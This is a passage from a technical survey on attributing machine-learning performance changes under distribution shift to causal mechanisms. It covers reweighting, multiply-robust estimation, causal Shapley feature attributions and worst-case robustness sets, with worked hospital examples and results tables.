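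High-dimensional data make this condition hard to meet. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* trained its classifiers on scans of only 53 patients. To limit overfitting, the researchers penalised classifiers whose output changed abruptly and used altered copies of the scans. These measures keep the weights moderate but can also hide a real difference between hospitals.

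### Errors in a case with known shares

Zhang and colleagues measured the error of the estimated shares in the earlier system with one input and one outcome, where the correct shares are −0.064 for P(X) and 0.169 for P(Y | X). They used half of each sample to train the classifiers and half to calculate the attribution. The table gives the mean squared error. The last row, calculated from the correct shares, gives the error from always reporting zero.

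| Sample size | Boosted trees, P(X) | Boosted trees, P(Y \| X) | Logistic regression, P(X) | Logistic regression, P(Y \| X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 50,000 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Always reporting zero | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.028 |

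The main experiments used boosted trees. With these and 1,000 samples, the typical error for P(Y | X) is about 0.18 (the square root of 0.031), which is larger than the correct share, so the estimate is no better than reporting zero. With 50,000 samples, the typical error is about 0.045, roughly a quarter of the correct share. The error does not fall steadily between these sample sizes. The lower figure at 100 samples is probably luck, since its reported spread is 0.020.

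Zhang and colleagues conclude that logistic regression is biased but gives relatively small errors. For P(X), however, its error at every sample size is the same as if it had always reported zero, so it may have detected none of the share due to P(X). For P(Y | X), it did better than boosted trees from 1,000 to 10,000 samples. They also tried KLIEP, which estimates the ratio of two distributions directly, but it did not converge on small samples and took too long on large ones.

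The slow improvement has a cause that better classifiers would not remove. For a record with input x, the average squared weight for P(Y | X) is

exp[ (θ2 − θ1)² x² / σY² ] = exp(x²)

The source density of x falls off as exp[−(x − 1)²], too slowly to offset this growth, so the average squared weight over all records is infinite. Even with exact weights, a rare record with a large x can outweigh thousands of others. This system has only two mechanisms and full overlap, so neither a short candidate list nor overlap guarantees a stable estimate.

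The intensive care study suggests that small samples can make attributions imprecise. The 16.2% share for age reported earlier comes from the 2022 version of the paper. In the 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues used only 250 records from the South, and age accounted for 29.5% of the rise in the Brier score. The versions may differ in other ways, but a hospital should not treat either percentage as precise.

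The alternatives have similar problems. In the same two-variable system, Zhang and colleagues found very high variance in the KL term for P(Y | X), which they attribute to how the divergence was estimated. Zhou and colleagues report that the 2021 method is sensitive to outliers and that its estimated contributions usually do not sum exactly to the observed change.

### Combining regression with reweighting

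*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* adds regression so that the results depend less on accurate weights. Suppose an analyst wants to know what the first hospital's death rate would be if it had the second hospital's age mix, and the correct answer is 15.8%.

One way is to learn the risk of death at each age from the first hospital, 3% for younger and 19% for older patients, and average these risks over the second hospital's patients. The other is to average the first hospital's deaths using weights of 0.4 for younger patients and 1.6 for older ones. The combined estimator starts with the regression and uses the weights to correct its errors:

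estimate = average predicted risk in the target + weighted average of (outcome − predicted risk) in the source

In the table, the wrong regression predicts 11% for everyone, and the wrong weights are all equal to one.

| Regression | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 15.8% | 0 | 15.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 11.0% | +4.8 points | 15.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.0% | 0 | 11.0% |

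If the regression is right, its errors average zero at every age, so even wrong weights introduce no bias. The correction exactly cancels the regression's error when only the weights are right. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining error is roughly the product of the two errors, so the estimator can work well with flexible models whose errors shrink slowly as data are added. Feng and colleagues apply the same kind of correction to a model's loss when they estimate their three-term split.

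With more mechanisms, the regressions are nested. To switch only the blood-pressure mechanism, for example, the analyst first regresses death on age and blood pressure at the first hospital, then regresses those predictions on age at the second hospital, and finally averages the result over the first hospital's ages. Each regression has its own correction and its own weights. The estimate is "multiply robust", meaning that it is still right if either the regression or the weights are right at every step, even if it isn't the same one each time.

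The additional protection takes a lot of computation when combined with Shapley values. With 20 mechanisms, each coalition can require up to 38 models, so the total can reach about 40 million if coalitions share none. A practical reason to switch the mechanisms in causal order instead is that this involves only 19 hybrids, each with one regression and one classifier.

### The estimator in simulations and on wages

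The simulations in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* used three variables, with arrows from X1 to X2 and from both to the outcome Y, and 1,000 records in each dataset. All three mechanisms changed. The table gives the average absolute error of the Shapley value for Y's mechanism. The correct Shapley value is about −0.65.

| Models used | Regression only | Reweighting only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
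| Both correctly specified | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Weights misspecified | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Regression misspecified | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Both misspecified | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Neural networks | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.041 |
| Boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.079 | 0.041 |

The combined estimator matched or nearly matched the better of the two simple methods in every row, and with neural networks it beat both. Reweighting did especially poorly with boosted trees. For the mechanism of X2, its error was 0.120, compared with 0.037 for the combined estimator. However, reweighting had a smaller error than the combined estimator for the share of X1 with both neural networks and boosted trees.

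A second set of simulations used chains of 10 to 100 explanatory variables, with 2,000 records per dataset and attribution in causal order. The largest error in any share averaged 0.030 with 10 variables and 0.044 with 100. With reweighting alone, the averages were 0.041 and 0.055. Each altered mechanism shifted its variable's mean by 0.2, and the effect halved with every step along the chain. A change three steps before the outcome therefore shifted the outcome's mean by 0.025, which is less than the average largest error even with 10 variables. The method can handle 100 variables, but it can't reliably detect small changes far from the outcome with 2,000 records.

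The study also applied the estimator to the wage gap between men and women described earlier. It used 40% of about 32,500 records to fit the models, 10% to calibrate the classifiers and the remaining 50% for the estimates. This was enough data for the small, opposing contributions of education and occupation to both be statistically significant.

### An accurate estimate under the wrong graph

The multiply robust estimator protects the estimate of each hybrid distribution against a wrong regression, but not against a wrong graph, because the analyst's causal assumptions determine which hybrids to estimate. In the severity example with the reversed arrow, even a perfect estimator would return the two misleading shares, and more data would only narrow the confidence intervals around them.

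The estimator needs a correct causal order, but the analyst doesn't have to know every arrow in the graph. It also assumes that no unobserved variable both differs between the datasets and affects the inputs and the outcome. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* suggests that future work could calculate how much an unobserved cause of a given strength might change the results.

A wrong causal assumption also explains why reweighting did badly after the failed database join in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. The join made active customers look inactive, so the method gave more weight to customers who really were inactive and more likely to leave. Better classifiers would not have corrected this, since they would only have made the reweighted data match the wrong population more closely.

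### What the graph makes tractable

The 2025 imaging study uses reweighting without a regression to correct it. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 method replaces most of the estimated mechanisms with known arithmetic. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) addresses the instability of weights, though it is not an attribution method. It separates the systematic part of a shift, which reweighting can correct, from the irregular part, which acts as random variation and is better handled by pooling datasets. It outperformed other weighting methods on real data from multiple sites. So far it covers only averages, and it assumes that the irregular part is equally large for inputs and outcomes.

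A causal graph makes the individual estimates easier because each classifier uses only a variable and its parents. In a chain of 20 variables, no classifier needs more than two inputs. Without the graph, the classifier for the last factor of the chain rule would need all 20. But the graph does not limit how many weights an analyst has to multiply, which depends on how many mechanisms have changed.

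If only three of the 20 mechanisms have changed, each by as much as the age mix, 10,000 records still give about the same precision as 4,000 unweighted records, provided the analyst sets the other 17 weights to exactly one. But the tests for unchanged mechanisms are least reliable in small samples, where removing unnecessary weights would help most.

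## How a graph changes feature attributions for single predictions

Explaining a single prediction also involves an exponential number of distributions. For every subset of the model's features, SHAP uses the average output when only that subset is known. A model with d features has 2^d subsets, and each except the full set requires a distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. For 20 features, that makes 1,048,575 distributions.

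These distributions all describe one dataset, so they don't contradict each other as the candidate shifts did. The analyst still has to estimate them and decide which kind to use. A causal graph allows the analyst to derive them all from the d mechanisms, and it can rule out some of the orders in which features become known. Suppose four of 12 features must come before the other eight. Then only one in every 495 orders remains, and the calculation needs average outputs for 271 subsets of features instead of 4,096.

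### Four answers for the same prediction

Let X1 follow a standard normal distribution, and let X2 equal X1 plus independent standard normal noise, so X1 causes X2. The model outputs the value of X2, which is 3 for a record with X1 = 1 and X2 = 3. The average output is 0, so there are 3 units to divide between the two features.

| Method | Average output when only X1 is known | Orders used | Share of X1 | Share of X2 |
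|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore dependence | 0 | Both | 0 | 3 |
| Condition on known features | 1 | Both | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Intervene on known features | 1 | Both | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Causes first | 1 | X1 before X2 | 1 | 2 |

If the analyst ignores dependence, X2 keeps its overall distribution when X1 is known, so X1 contributes nothing. Conditioning uses only records with X1 = 1, in which X2 averages 1. X1 then contributes 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.5. The causes-first rule allows only the order with X1 first, so X1 contributes 1.

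Intervening means setting X1 to 1 and letting X2 respond. In general, the known features are fixed at their values, and each unknown feature follows its own mechanism:

P(unknown features | known features set by intervention) = ∏ (j unknown) P(Xj | parents of Xj)

The d mechanisms are enough for all the subsets if there are no hidden common causes. The formula resembles the one for a hybrid distribution, but it replaces some mechanisms with fixed values instead of their target versions.

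Conditioning and intervening give the same answer here, but they differ for a model that outputs x1, which is 1 for the same record. Among records with X2 = 3, X1 averages 1.5, so conditioning attributes 0.75 to X2 and only 0.25 to X1, even though the model never uses X2 and X2 has no effect on X1. Setting X2 to 3 by intervention leaves the average of X1 at 0, so X1 receives the full attribution of 1.

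The two methods also give different results if the arrow is reversed. If X2 caused X1 and the model output x2, setting X1 would not affect X2, so the interventional shares would be 0 for X1 and 3 for X2. The conditional shares would still be 0.5 and 2.5, because they depend only on the joint distribution.

The older patient with low blood pressure described at the beginning has a predicted risk of death 29 percentage points above average. All four methods give different feature attributions for this prediction.

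| Method | Age | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore dependence | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| Condition on known features | 7.5 | 21.5 |
| Intervene on known features | 11.0 | 18.0 |
| Causes first | 8.0 | 21.0 |

Among patients observed to have low blood pressure, 75% are older, and the average predicted risk is 33%. If a drug lowered everyone's blood pressure, only half of those with low blood pressure would be older, and the average predicted risk would be 26%. Conditioning therefore attributes some of age's effect to blood pressure.

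### The case for each method

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for ignoring dependence between features. Two of them later worked on the graph-based 2021 method for attributing distribution changes. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number the model receives. Changing the age typed into the model doesn't change the blood pressure typed into it, even if ageing affects real blood pressure. The inputs have no causal arrows between them, so the others keep their overall distribution when we intervene on one.

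SHAP's theoretical justification uses conditional averages, but its software approximates them with unconditional ones. Janzing and colleagues consider the unconditional averages conceptually right and the theoretical justification wrong. They think attempts to bring the software closer to conditional averages have made it worse.

The usual argument for conditioning is that ignoring dependence between features creates unrealistic records. For example, combining one patient's systolic blood pressure with another's diastolic pressure can produce a patient whose systolic pressure is the lower of the two, which is impossible. The model was not trained on such patients, so its output for them is little evidence of how it normally behaves. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) credits Aas and colleagues with showing that explanations can be wrong for this reason when features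 are highly correlated.

Heskes and colleagues prefer interventions because they want to explain a feature's total effect, including its effect through other features. They divide each share into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the average output when the feature takes its known value and the distribution of the other unknown features stays the same. The indirect part is the further change when those other features respond. For the older patient, 9.5 of age's 11 points are direct and 1.5 come through blood pressure.

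Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, propose restricting the feature orders instead. They object to the symmetry property. If X1 causes X2 and X2 is an exact copy of X1, conditional Shapley values split the credit equally between them, which hides the known direction of cause and effect. Asymmetric Shapley values assign a weight to each order, and the other three Shapley properties hold for any choice of weights. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value.

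The weights can favour root causes by putting causes first, or immediate causes by putting effects first. For the older patient, putting effects first would give blood pressure 22 points and age 7. The graph is the same in both cases, so the analyst still has to decide which kind of explanation to give.

Heskes and colleagues consider interventions a more direct and robust way to use causal knowledge than restricting the orders. The dispute resembles the one over Zhou and colleagues' revised method, which switches mechanisms only in causal order. Neither dispute has a purely mathematical answer. An analyst who wants to know which inputs a model uses has good reason to ignore dependence between the features, because doing so always gives an unused input a share of zero. But explaining how a patient came to have a high predicted risk requires the arrows between the features.

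### Working with part of a graph

These methods can use a partial causal order. *shapr* (2025) describes software for R and Python in which the user arranges features in groups, with arrows between groups but not within them. For causal Shapley values, the user must also state whether hidden common causes affect each group.

That choice matters because setting one of two correlated vital signs changes the other if they influence each other, but not if a hidden cause produces the correlation. Suppose the user puts X1 and X2 from the earlier example in a single group. For the model that outputs x2, their causal shares are 0 and 3 with a hidden cause, and 0.5 and 2.5 with mutual influence. The software can't determine from a single dataset which assumption is correct.

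Asymmetric Shapley values require even less knowledge. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that an analyst who knows only one causal ancestor can put it first and weight all orders of the remaining features equally. With five features, this leaves 24 of the 120 orders.

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines any set of required orderings with a weight for each feature. A higher weight makes a feature more likely to come late in the ordering, where the graph allows it. An analyst can vary one weight at a time to see which attributions depend on choices that the graph leaves open.

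They tested this on census data with 12 features. Unlike in the examples above, the payoff was averaged over many people. It was the average probability that the model gave to each person's true income class. One graph required only that age, race, sex and native country come before the other eight features. A second had 26 arrows, including one from education to occupation. The researchers chose these arrows with the help of ChatGPT. The features' shares differed noticeably between the two graphs. When the weights varied, the shares of native country and relationship status were the least stable.

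Lee and colleagues also tested small changes to the detailed graph, deleting 12 arrows and adding 20, each on its own. They measured the effect of each change by treating the 12 shares as a vector and dividing the length of its change by its original length. Most changes gave a ratio below 0.05 and a correlation above 0.97 between the old and new shares. A few arrows mattered much more, so an analyst can use this test to decide which arrows to check first.

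These results do not show that small errors in the graph are generally harmless. Each single change deleted or added an arrow. None reversed one, and reversals can do the most damage in attribution to mechanisms. The graph also affected only which orders were permitted, since the average outputs came from similar records in the data whichever graph the researchers used. In causal Shapley values, a wrong arrow would change those averages too.

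### Giving credit to arrows

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to the causes-first rule because it never credits a cause for what it adds once its effects are known. Older age raises the patient's predicted risk by 14 points when the low blood pressure is already known, but the causes-first rule counts only the 8 points that age adds when nothing else is known.

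DAG-SHAP uses the graph's arrows as players, including those from the features to the model's output. Switching on an arrow sends the patient's own value along it, while arrows that are off carry values from the general population. The arrows into a feature must be switched on before the arrows out of it, which allows three orders for the hospital model.

| Order of switching | Age → blood pressure | Age → prediction | Blood pressure → prediction |
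|---|---|---|---|
| As in the columns | 1 | 7 | 21 |
| Age → prediction last | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Age → prediction first | 3 | 5 | 21 |
| Average | 1.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 |

A feature's share is the sum of the values on its outgoing arrows, so age gets 10.3 points and blood pressure gets 18.7. Age's share is larger than under the causes-first rule, but slightly smaller than under causal Shapley values.

For the two-feature model that outputs x2, DAG-SHAP gives the same shares as the causes-first rule, 1 and 2. Sun and colleagues use an example in which the output is the larger of X1 and X2. They report shares of 1.5 for X1 and 0.5 for X2 and conclude that the cause should get more than its effect. But they start from an output of zero, although the average output in their system is 1. Starting from the average, both features get 0.5, so the example does not show that the cause deserves more than its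 effect. DAG-SHAP still gives the cause more than symmetric interventions do, which would give it 0.25.

The table shows each method's average absolute difference from benchmark shares in their experiments with neural networks on one simulated dataset and two real ones.

| Method | Simulated data | Census income | Young men's wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ignore dependence | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
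| Condition | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Intervene | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Causes first | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

The benchmark strongly favours DAG-SHAP because both give credit to arrows. To construct the benchmark, the researchers split each cause into several copies with one outgoing arrow each, calculated causes-first shares for the copies and added them up. The other methods' differences from the benchmark therefore show how far they depart from giving credit to arrows, but don't establish that their explanations are wrong.

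The method also handled larger graphs in the experiments. With 100 features and 200 arrows, a sample of 128 orders took 57.5 seconds on 128 processor threads. Two independent samples of this size differed by about 5% on average.

### Using gradients for thousands of features

Even a minute per prediction is too slow for many uses, and gene data can have thousands of features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* avoids coalitions and builds on integrated gradients, which moves the inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values. At each step, integrated gradients multiplies the model's sensitivity to a feature by the change in that feature. It then adds up the results over all the steps.

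The causal version first trains a model to predict each feature from its parents. It then credits the parents with the part of the feature's change that the model predicts, and the feature itself with the rest. In the two-feature example, moving both features from 0 to their actual values raises X2 by 3. The model predicts a rise of 1 from X1, so X1 gets 1 and X2 gets 2, again matching the causes-first rule.

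An exact Shapley calculation takes time proportional to 2^d, whereas this method takes time proportional to d² at worst. In a sparse graph, where the number of arrows grows only in proportion to the number of features, it takes time proportional to d. Its advantage over practical Shapley methods is smaller, because estimating causal Shapley values from a fixed number of sampled orders also takes time proportional to d², though sampling adds random error.

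In tests on simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features, the method's ranking of features without parents correlated nearly perfectly with the ranking by the true effects of changing each feature. Causal Shapley values did almost as well but took hours instead of minutes, even with only ten sampled orders, or four in the largest tests.

They also applied the method to 6,941 genes in blood cells, some of them treated with interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response. Training the parent models and explaining 5,090 cells took about 3.8 hours. The causal method ranked the genes that regulate the response higher than two graph-free methods did. But only 34% to 52% of its ten highest-ranked genes, depending on the cell type, were genes whose activity had clearly changed, compared with 94% to 100% for the graph-free methods. The researchers explain that regulators often change little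 themselves while causing large changes in other genes.

A method that moves credit towards the top of a supplied graph will favour regulators, because the graph places them there. To test whether the method did more than copy the graph, the researchers applied it to simulated cells undergoing six different changes. They supplied the same graph for every cell, and the method still ranked the right regulators highly for each change. One of the two graph-free methods did so for two of the six changes, and the other did so for none.

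This makes the method useful for finding causes in biology but less useful for finding faults in a model. It can credit a gene that the model never uses if that gene affects genes that the model does use. The paper calls the method "true to the data rather than to the model" and does not recommend it for debugging unusual model behaviour.

### Why a feature attribution does not identify the harmful shift

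None of these methods identifies which shift made a model worse. In the simplest case, P(Y | X) changes and the inputs do not. The model's output for each patient stays the same and the calculation does not use the outcomes, so every feature's share stays the same however many more errors the model makes. Attribution to mechanisms can detect this shift because P(Y | X) is one of the mechanisms that can receive a share.

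A covariate shift can change the attributions, but the change doesn't identify the cause of a rise in the model's error. In the earlier case where the second hospital differs only in its age mix, that mix accounts for the whole rise. If an analyst explains the same older patient's prediction using the second hospital's distribution, age's conditional share falls from 7.5 points to 2.7, because being older is less unusual there, while blood pressure's share stays at about 21.5. An analyst who went by the largest share would investigate blood pressure, even though its mechanism has not changed.

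In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found a further problem in an experiment with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They added a translucent watermark to some of the photographs and trained neural networks on three versions of the data. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the animal. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The table gives each network's AUROC on each kind of test data.

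| Watermark in training | Tested on mostly dogs | Tested on half of each | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| On half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| On none | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first network relied on the watermark and did much worse when the watermark no longer indicated a dog. The second did about equally well on all three kinds of test data. A useful explanation should show a clear difference between these two networks.

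Clark and colleagues applied five common attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. For all three networks, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the image's average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. Across the networks, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained with the watermark mostly on dogs or on half the images of each animal explained only 2% to 3%.

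They conclude that visual prominence mainly determines the attributions. An experiment with a reversed colour scale, in which bright pixels had low values instead of high ones, supports this. The images contained the same information and the networks performed about as well, but some of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

However, high importance for the watermark isn't always a mistake. The network trained without watermarks also did worse when most dogs had one, so the watermark did affect its predictions. The study used only one type of neural network, kept the attribution methods' default settings, and did not test the graph-based methods described above. It shows that a highlighted watermark is weak evidence that a network has learned to rely on watermarks, but not that all feature attributions are equally unreliable.

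Even knowing exactly what the network uses would not identify the shift. Clark and colleagues illustrate this with a photographer who watermarks every picture and prefers photographing dogs. In the causal graph, arrows run from the photographer to the watermark and to the kind of animal. The network could perform worse because the photographer supplies fewer pictures, starts photographing as many cats as dogs, or redesigns the watermark. An old picture of a dog would get the same attribution in all three cases, as long as the network and the reference data stayed the same. To tell the cases apart, an analyst would need images from before and after the change and a record of who took each one.

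## Explanations and models that must hold under a set of shifts

Every attribution method described so far needs data from both the original and the shifted distribution. A hospital about to share a model has only its own records, so it has to decide which shifts are possible and work out how much harm the worst of them could do. The size of that harm depends heavily on which shifts the hospital considers possible. In the hospital example, the model's average squared error is 0.082 at the first hospital, and the table shows how high it could rise elsewhere if the risk of death given age and blood pressure stays the same.

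| Shifts allowed | Worst case | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in P(X) | All patients are older and have low blood pressure | 0.240 |
| Any change in P(age) only | All patients are older | 0.135 |
| A change in P(age) to at most 80% older patients | 80% are older | 0.114 |

The last two rows rely on the causal graph, because they assume that blood pressure keeps its mechanism when the age mix changes.

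### An explanation trained for the worst case

Explanations can also fail under a shift. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) studies simple models, such as a logistic regression or a short set of rules, that explain a complex model by imitating it. An explanation's fidelity is the share of records on which it gives the same prediction as the complex model. Suppose that two inputs, x1 and x2, are always equal and that the complex model predicts 1 whenever x2 is at least zero. An explanation that predicts 1 whenever x1 is at least zero has perfect fidelity, although it uses the wrong input, and its fidelity can fall once a shift makes the two inputs differ.

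Their method, ROPE, looks for the explanation with the smallest error under the worst shift in a set. Each shift adds a fixed amount δi to input i in every record, and the set contains all shifts with

|δ1| + … + |δn| ≤ s0 and |δi| ≤ δmax for every i

ROPE is meant to cover changes of limited size in a few inputs. Limiting the number of changed inputs would make the optimisation hard, so ROPE limits the sum of the changes instead. Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the resulting set of shifts includes every shift they wanted to cover, but this is true only if δmax is at most 1. With s0 = 1 and δmax = 2, for example, the set excludes raising a single input by 2.

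The objective is

minimise over explanations E: max over δ of the average loss between E(x) and the model's output, under the shifted distribution

This is still hard to calculate, so ROPE minimises an upper bound in which every record has its own worst δ. The bound also covers more kinds of shift, because moving records separately can change the correlations between inputs, while adding the same δ to every record leaves them unchanged. If the bound is at most ε for an absolute loss, a permitted change in one input changes the outputs of the explanation and the model by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.

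Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 31,000 defendants on bail in two American states, 19,000 students in two school districts and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. They built explanations of a neural network with data from one place and measured the explanations' fidelity in both places. LIME and SHAP explain single predictions, so the researchers combined several local explanations from each method into one for the whole model. MUSE produces sets of rules.

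| Explanation | Bail: original / shifted | School: original / shifted | Health: original / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.78 |

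The version with several rule sets had the highest fidelity before and after every shift. A small drop in fidelity does not guarantee high fidelity after a shift. The single logistic regression lost no fidelity on the school data, but its fidelity of 0.57 was still below SHAP's 0.59 after the shift.

In another test, the "complex" model was a logistic regression, so its true coefficients were known. The coefficients ROPE learned from shifted data were a distance of 2.69 from the true ones, compared with 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. On synthetic data, ROPE's fidelity fell by less than 10% when the correlations between inputs changed.

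These results show that training against changes in a few inputs also helps with other shifts. The differences between two states or counties surely involved many inputs at once, so the results are not evidence that the guarantee covered those differences.

### Changing an input and changing a mechanism

ROPE's set treats the inputs as if none caused another. Suppose instead that X1 causes X2, with X2 = X1 + noise, and that the model outputs f = x1 − x2. Raising x1 alone by 1 raises f by 1. If the mean of X1 rises by 1 and the mechanism for X2 stays the same, the mean of X2 also rises by 1, so the mean of f does not change.

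This difference can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose X1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.01. One explanation always outputs 0, and the other outputs x1 − 0.8x2. The table gives their average squared distance from f.

| Explanation | No shift | Worst case if one input changes by up to 1 | Worst case if the mean of X1 changes by up to 1 and X2 follows |
|---|---|---|---|
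| Always 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| x1 − 0.8x2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The second explanation is much better under ROPE's kind of shift. If only the mechanism of X1 can change, the first is better, even though it includes neither input. It is accurate because x1 and x2 nearly cancel, and they continue to as long as X2 follows X1.

That ranking depends on both the graph and which mechanisms can change. If the average of X2 for a given X1 could also move by 1, the first explanation would again have an error of 1.01. Any change in the two inputs can be written as a pair of mechanism shifts. For example, raising x1 alone by 1 is the same as raising the mean of X1 by 1 and lowering the average of X2 for a given X1 by 1. Under the graph, this requires two matching changes, so an analyst who expects few mechanisms to change would consider it unlikely.

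*On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2021) uses the same two equations, with income as X1 and savings as X2. The set of people similar to a given person is usually a disc of radius ε around that person's income and savings. The paper instead adds changes with a combined size of at most ε to the two equations, and lets a change in income carry over to savings. The resulting set is an ellipse that stretches towards people whose income and savings are both higher or both lower.

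The ellipse has the same area as the disc, so this use of a graph does not make the set smaller. Its effect on the worst case depends on the model. For x1 − x2, the largest possible change in output falls from 1.41ε to ε. For x1 + x2, it rises from 1.41ε to 2.24ε, because income and savings now move together. A graph yields a smaller set only when combined with a judgement about which mechanisms will stay the same, or how far the others can move.

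### Limiting how far a mechanism can move

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) provide a way to state such limits in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*. They use only source data to look for the shift that most increases a fixed model's average loss. In their main example, a model predicts a disease from a patient's age, a laboratory test result and whether a doctor ordered the test. Doctors order the test more often for sick patients, so knowing whether it was ordered helps predict the disease, but another hospital may have a different testing policy.

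They describe a change in policy with a shift function, which they add to the log-odds of ordering the test:

new log-odds = old log-odds + s(Y; δ), where s(Y; δ) = δ0 for healthy patients and δ1 for sick ones

In the simulation, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones, or log-odds of about −1 and 1. Setting δ0 and δ1 both to 1 raises these rates to 50% and 88%. The analyst limits the size of δ, and the distributions within that limit form the parametric robustness set. The change in log-odds has to follow a simple formula, but the original log-odds can depend on age and disease in any way.

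Without a limit, the worst policy tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would adopt. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) limits shifts differently, by searching for the worst subpopulation of a given size. Thams and colleagues show that this can produce the same policy. Since 27% of healthy patients have a test and 27% of sick patients don't, a subpopulation with 20% of each group can consist entirely of tested healthy patients and untested sick ones.

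Reweighting the source records for every candidate δ would bring back the problem of unstable weights, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near the source instead. For a single parameter δ, the formula is

average loss ≈ source loss + aδ + ½bδ²

In the simplest case, where the shift adds δ to the log-odds of a yes-or-no variable, a is the average covariance between the loss and that variable among records with the same parent values. The coefficient b involves a similar covariance with the variable's squared deviation from its mean. Both can be estimated from source data alone.

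For age in the hospital example, a is 0.0267 and b is zero. If δ = 0.5, which makes 62% of patients older, the formula gives an error of 0.0950, and the exact value is 0.0947. If δ = 1.39, which makes 80% of patients older, the formula gives 0.119, and the exact value is 0.114. The approximation gets worse as the shift grows, which the paper also proves in general.

They tested the method on the same task as Zhang and colleagues, predicting gender from generated celebrity photographs. The shifts, which had 31 parameters in total, changed how attributes such as baldness and lipstick depended on their causes. The table compares the worst shifts found by the approximation and by reweighting, averaged over 100 simulations.

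| Search method | Accuracy before the shift | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 91.2% | 86.3% | 87.4% | 0.01 seconds |
| Reweighting | 91.2% | 82.1% | 88.9% | 2.14 seconds |

The approximation found a more harmful shift than reweighting did in 96% of simulations. Reweighting predicted a much larger drop in accuracy than actually occurred, probably because the search settled on shifts where its estimates were unstable. One typical harmful shift raised the proportion of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the proportion of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. Making the limit on δ four times as large increased the average drop in accuracy from 3.8 to 23 percentage points.

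The calculation also works for factors that are not mechanisms. For instance, an analyst could ignore age and change only P(test ordered | disease), keeping P(age, test result | disease, test ordered) fixed. But the age distribution would then change along with the testing policy, which makes no causal sense. An analyst can therefore calculate a worst case without the graph, but needs the graph to make it plausible.

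### Letting chosen mechanisms change in any way

Sometimes nobody knows how much a mechanism might change, especially when people have an incentive to change it. In *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021) let the analyst choose which mechanisms may change, then allow any change in them. Their structural version also allows the variables those mechanisms determine to have new causes. The other mechanisms must stay fixed, and every variable must have a finite number of possible values.

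The main step replaces an average with a maximum. Suppose the mechanism for blood pressure can change in any way but the age mix can't. At each age, the worst case is the blood pressure with the higher risk of death. The death rate can then rise from 11% to at most ½ × 12% + ½ × 40% = 26%. For larger graphs, the algorithm arranges the calculation as a network of sums and products, then replaces each sum over a variable whose mechanism can change with a maximum. The result is always an upper bound, though it can be higher than the true worst case.

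In the case study, a car insurer predicts whether a customer's medical claims will be high, using age, driving history and type of car. Customers might hide an accident or choose a different car to get a lower premium. The table shows upper bounds on how often claims are high and how often the insurer fails to predict this, both as a percentage of all customers.

| Mechanisms that can change | High claims predicted as low | High claims |
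|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Cushioning in the car | 6.1% | 12.9% |
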